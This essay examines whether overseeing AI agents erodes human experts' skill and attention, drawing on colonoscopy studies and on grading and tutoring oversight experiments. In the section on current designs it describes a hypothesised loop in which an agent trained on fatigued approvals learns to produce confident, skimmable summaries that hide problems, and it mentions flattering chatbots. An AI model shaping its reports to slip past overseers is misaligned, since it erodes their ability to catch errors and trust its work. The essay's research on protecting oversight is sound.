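A record of the ibuprofen case would show how the doctor handled one draft, but not whether a year of approving drafts had made her worse at noticing such dangers. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how this can happen and called it an irony of automation. Automation takes over the routine part of a job and leaves people with the rare, difficult cases it can't handle. But people keep up the skill and awareness they need for difficult cases by doing routine work, so better automation leaves them with harder cases and less practice.

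Suppose a doctor used to see 500 patients a year with a cough, and an AI now handles 480 of them and sends her the 20 unusual cases. She no longer hears the ordinary coughs that taught her to recognize an unusual one, and if the AI fails, she has to treat everybody.

### The case that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents. They start from the claim that nobody can list an agent's possible mistakes in advance or reliably catch them by reading its finished work, so somebody has to oversee it while it runs. The rest of the argument has three premises:

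| Premise | Evidence about AI agents | Evidence from other technology |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight needs skill in the task and awareness of what the system is doing | Interviews with developers | Experiments on automation, some from the 1990s |
| Using AI for long periods erodes both | Interviews and personal accounts | Studies of colonoscopy, essay writing and students' use of chatbots |
| Current designs speed up the erosion | Interviews and reports of approval fatigue | Studies of chatbots that flatter their users |

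They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second has the weakest direct support, because none of the studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite measured people's skill before and after months of overseeing agents. The developers in the interviews felt distant from the code they had to review, and some assumed that an agent would follow its plan. The personal accounts include an anonymous Reddit post. In the essay study, people who wrote with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions, but this does not show that they had become worse at checking an AI's work.

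Most of this evidence also concerns people who use AI to do a task, while the conclusion is about people who oversee AI. Mitchell and colleagues focus on users who do both, such as a developer who delegates her coding to an agent and approves its steps. She may well lose skill, but probably because she has stopped writing code rather than because she oversees the agent. A senior physician who audits ten AI cases a week and otherwise treats patients has given up very little practice.

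For the third premise, Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents produce long records faster than anyone can read them and keep asking for approval. They also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired overseer approves whatever sounds fluent and confident. If developers treat these approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them, it learns to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the next tired overseer is even less likely to notice a problem. This is plausible, since people tend to prefer chatbots that agree with them, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk and don't show that it has happened to any agent in use.

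One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. The reply is that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent acts and needs her to authorise what it does. This is a good reason to think adapting will be harder, but only studies that follow overseers over time could show whether people can do it.

### Friction, rotation and practice

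Mitchell and colleagues collect more than twenty remedies. Some add friction at the moment of decision, for example by having the overseer record her own view before she sees the agent's, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" Others save her attention, for example by having her review a finished unit of work instead of each small step.

A third group of measures involves monitoring the overseer. An organisation could track whether she is approving faster while the work gets more complex, or plant errors and see whether she catches them. If she misses some, it could give her a break, a different task or more training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge her performance.

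The remaining remedies are changes to the job itself, such as enforced breaks, shifts, rotation between work with and without AI, regular practice of the underlying task without AI, and an end to targets that reward people for approving a lot. Mitchell and colleagues also want the overseer to be someone who doesn't benefit from the approval.

They tested none of these remedies, and they mark two of the monitoring methods as new proposals. For many of the others, they cite research from other settings. In an experiment published in 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that making people think before relying on an AI's advice reduced overreliance, though people liked such designs less. The support for planted errors comes partly from airport security, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of bags, and the support for rotation comes partly from a 1996 study of people monitoring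 automated systems. It is unknown whether any of these remedies would preserve the skill of someone who oversees AI agents for a year.

Most of the remedies target attention. Only a few, mainly unaided practice, retraining and rotation, would do much to maintain skill. Research on colonoscopy provides an unplanned test of rotation.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a literature search that found only one study with direct evidence of lost skill after exposure to medical AI. That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), examined four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. As part of a trial, it came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies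 done without AI in roughly the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall. They found about six advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per 100 colonoscopies in both periods.

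The study was observational, and the arrival of AI wasn't the only difference between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of eligible colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the AI arrived. But they had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't tell whether busier doctors had hurried. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that there were several reasons for caution about blaming AI alone.

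The cause is even less certain because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they had the AI's help in the second period, which is also below the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may look helpful in trials partly because it makes doctors in the comparison group worse, which could be right. But a change in the patients or the workload would also have lowered the second-period detection rates both with and without AI, and would explain why detection with AI was no better than before AI was introduced.

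Even if the AI was responsible, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues reason similarly when they argue that the doctors' skills were unlikely to have drifted for other reasons in that time. They suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes moved less when polyp-detection software was running. If that habit carried over to days without AI, doctors would miss more adenomas even though they could still recognise one just as well.

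### Two studies that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

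| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group had clearly gained or lost skill after the AI was gone. The AI had helped the inexperienced doctors find more polyps without teaching them to find more by themselves. They still appear to be ahead in the last column, but their patients were older by then, and the difference almost vanished after adjustment.

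Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after removing the AI completely, while the doctors in the Polish study were still using it on other days. They therefore suggest that the harm may fade once doctors stop using AI. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may have kept their skill because they never relied on the software, which didn't help them. The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, its results are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

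A Japanese study resembles the Polish one more closely, because doctors there also did some colonoscopies with AI and some without during the same period. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Taishi Okumura and colleagues studied a centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They compared 2,356 patients examined with AI over three years with 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving, and the others stayed about the same. However, ordinary learning over the three years could have hidden a small loss of skill.

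Together, these studies make lasting loss of skill look less likely than the Polish result alone suggested, at least for a visual task in which the doctor still holds the instrument and searches for herself. They don't rule out a temporary lapse of attention. In the second Polish period, doctors did nearly half of the colonoscopies (648 of 1,382) without AI, so if AI did cause the decline, rotating between aided and unaided work wasn't enough to prevent it. But if something else caused the decline, there may have been no loss of skill for rotation to prevent.

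None of the three studies followed people who approved an AI's work instead of doing the work themselves. A physician who signs AI-written drafts all day does far less of the task herself than a doctor who performs a colonoscopy with AI-drawn boxes on the screen, so she may lose more skill.

### Experts who graded the tests again

Attention also depends on whether people understand the job and find it worth doing. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 people with grading experience in psychology or computer science took part in four workshops. The researchers gave them 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

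Most of the experts started by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, but they soon found this unachievable and frustrating. "You still had to read everything," one said. Another said she knew she was supposed to oversee the AI, but she fell back into old habits because the answers looked like an ordinary exam. Her group thought that knowing more about how the AI worked would have made it easier to change roles.

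On reflection, they preferred to check only some of the answers:

- answers with full marks, no marks or unusual content, where they expected the AI to do worst
- borderline tests, where a harsh mark could make a student fail
- answers that were easy or fun to check

A participant who looked for points the AI had wrongly awarded felt bad about taking them away from students, while one who looked for students about to fail unfairly found the task more rewarding.

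The participants then designed their own interfaces on paper. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests, because such buttons encourage people to regrade everything. Other designs sorted answers by type or by the AI's confidence, or reminded the user to take a break. One group added a "Board of Shame" for sharing students' oddest answers with other tutors.

Faas and colleagues studied how people approached the task, but didn't measure how many wrong grades each strategy caught. Checking only the extremes will miss mistakes in the middle, and a sample chosen for fun could miss mistakes anywhere. Regrading was slow, but it gave the experts their own judgement to compare with the AI's and kept them practising. A compromise would be to regrade 20 answers properly, at a minute each, and leave the other 62 unchecked.

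### Three months of reading a chatbot's conversations

Faas and colleagues followed eight statistics tutors for three months as they reviewed students' chats with an AI assistant. The tutors chose which conversations to read but still got bored. They called the work "tedious" and "like a chore", and one complained that it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They could manage the workload, but they were bothered by the repetition, the lack of contact with students, and not knowing whether their feedback had any effect.

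In week nine, the researchers changed six things:

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing conversations | Tutors valued the control and found the work more stimulating |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | It created a sense of community |
| An inbox with comments on tutors' feedback | Tutors valued it but wanted comments more often |
| A button for saving a conversation for later | Little discussed, though one tutor used it to raise cases with colleagues |
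| Messages to students | Tutors could correct a misunderstanding directly, but students couldn't reply |
| A revision of the AI based on tutors' earlier feedback | Tutors saw more point in the work but wanted continuous changes |

In questionnaires, seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery after the changes, and the eighth reported no difference. But the work remained repetitive, and tutors still doubted that their feedback mattered. All but one rated the task as sociable as before or less so, possibly because sharing conversations had made them notice how little contact they had with students.

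The tutors' other main problem was that nobody had told them how the assistant should behave, and no interface could have solved that. One tutor realised he had criticised something in one chat and its opposite in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that the teaching team has to set a standard and take responsibility for it.

The study covered eight tutors and about three weeks of use, and all six changes arrived at once, so it is hard to say which change helped or whether the effect would last. The end of term may also have made everything feel more burdensome. The study measured how tutors experienced the work. Tutors who enjoy it more are probably more likely to keep looking for bad explanations, but they won't necessarily find more of them.

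Some tutors said the best part was learning from the assistant's answers. But Faas and colleagues warn that an overseer who learns her standards from the AI becomes less able to judge it independently. If the assistant teaches her a misleading way to explain probability, she will approve when it gives that explanation to a student.

### Which jobs keep an expert in practice?

No study has assigned experts to different oversight jobs and compared their unaided skill a year later. What follows is therefore inference from what each job requires a doctor to do:

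| Job | What she still practises | What she may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | The whole task | Little, unless she starts to rely on the AI to catch her mistakes |
| Taking hard cases | Difficult diagnosis | Her sense of what ordinary cases look like |
| Planning | Choosing what to ask and rule out | Carrying out the plan |
| Watching live | Following an interview | Asking the questions and making the decision |
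| Approving, correcting or auditing | Judging somebody else's answer | Producing an answer from nothing |
| Writing rules | Weighing evidence | Contact with patients |

Deciding first seems best for keeping experts in practice, since they do all of the work before the AI checks it. It may even improve their work. At the clinics in Nairobi, clinicians who received the AI's alerts started to trigger fewer of them, though nobody tested them afterwards without the AI. But an organisation that adopted AI to save experts' time will be reluctant to have them decide first everywhere.

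Combining jobs may matter more than choosing the right one. The statistics tutors still taught weekly classes and graded exercises, so reading chats took away little of their practice. A physician could audit AI conversations one day a week and see patients on the other four. The risk is greatest for someone who only approves AI actions, and for a junior doctor who starts her career that way and never builds the skill. The Norwegian trial offers little evidence about such junior doctors, because even its inexperienced doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before it began.

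An approval job could also include some unaided work. Suppose a doctor approves 100 AI drafts a week, spending two minutes on each. If the clinic hid the draft in five randomly chosen cases and she answered those from scratch, at ten minutes each, she would spend 40 more minutes a week. This would give her practice, and the clinic could compare about 250 of her answers a year with the AI's, each pair written independently.

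Five cases a week may be far too few to maintain her skill, and the Polish study leaves some doubt about whether even half of her cases would be enough to keep her attentive. The clinic could find out by having another physician grade her unaided answers from the first month and from a year later, without knowing which were which.
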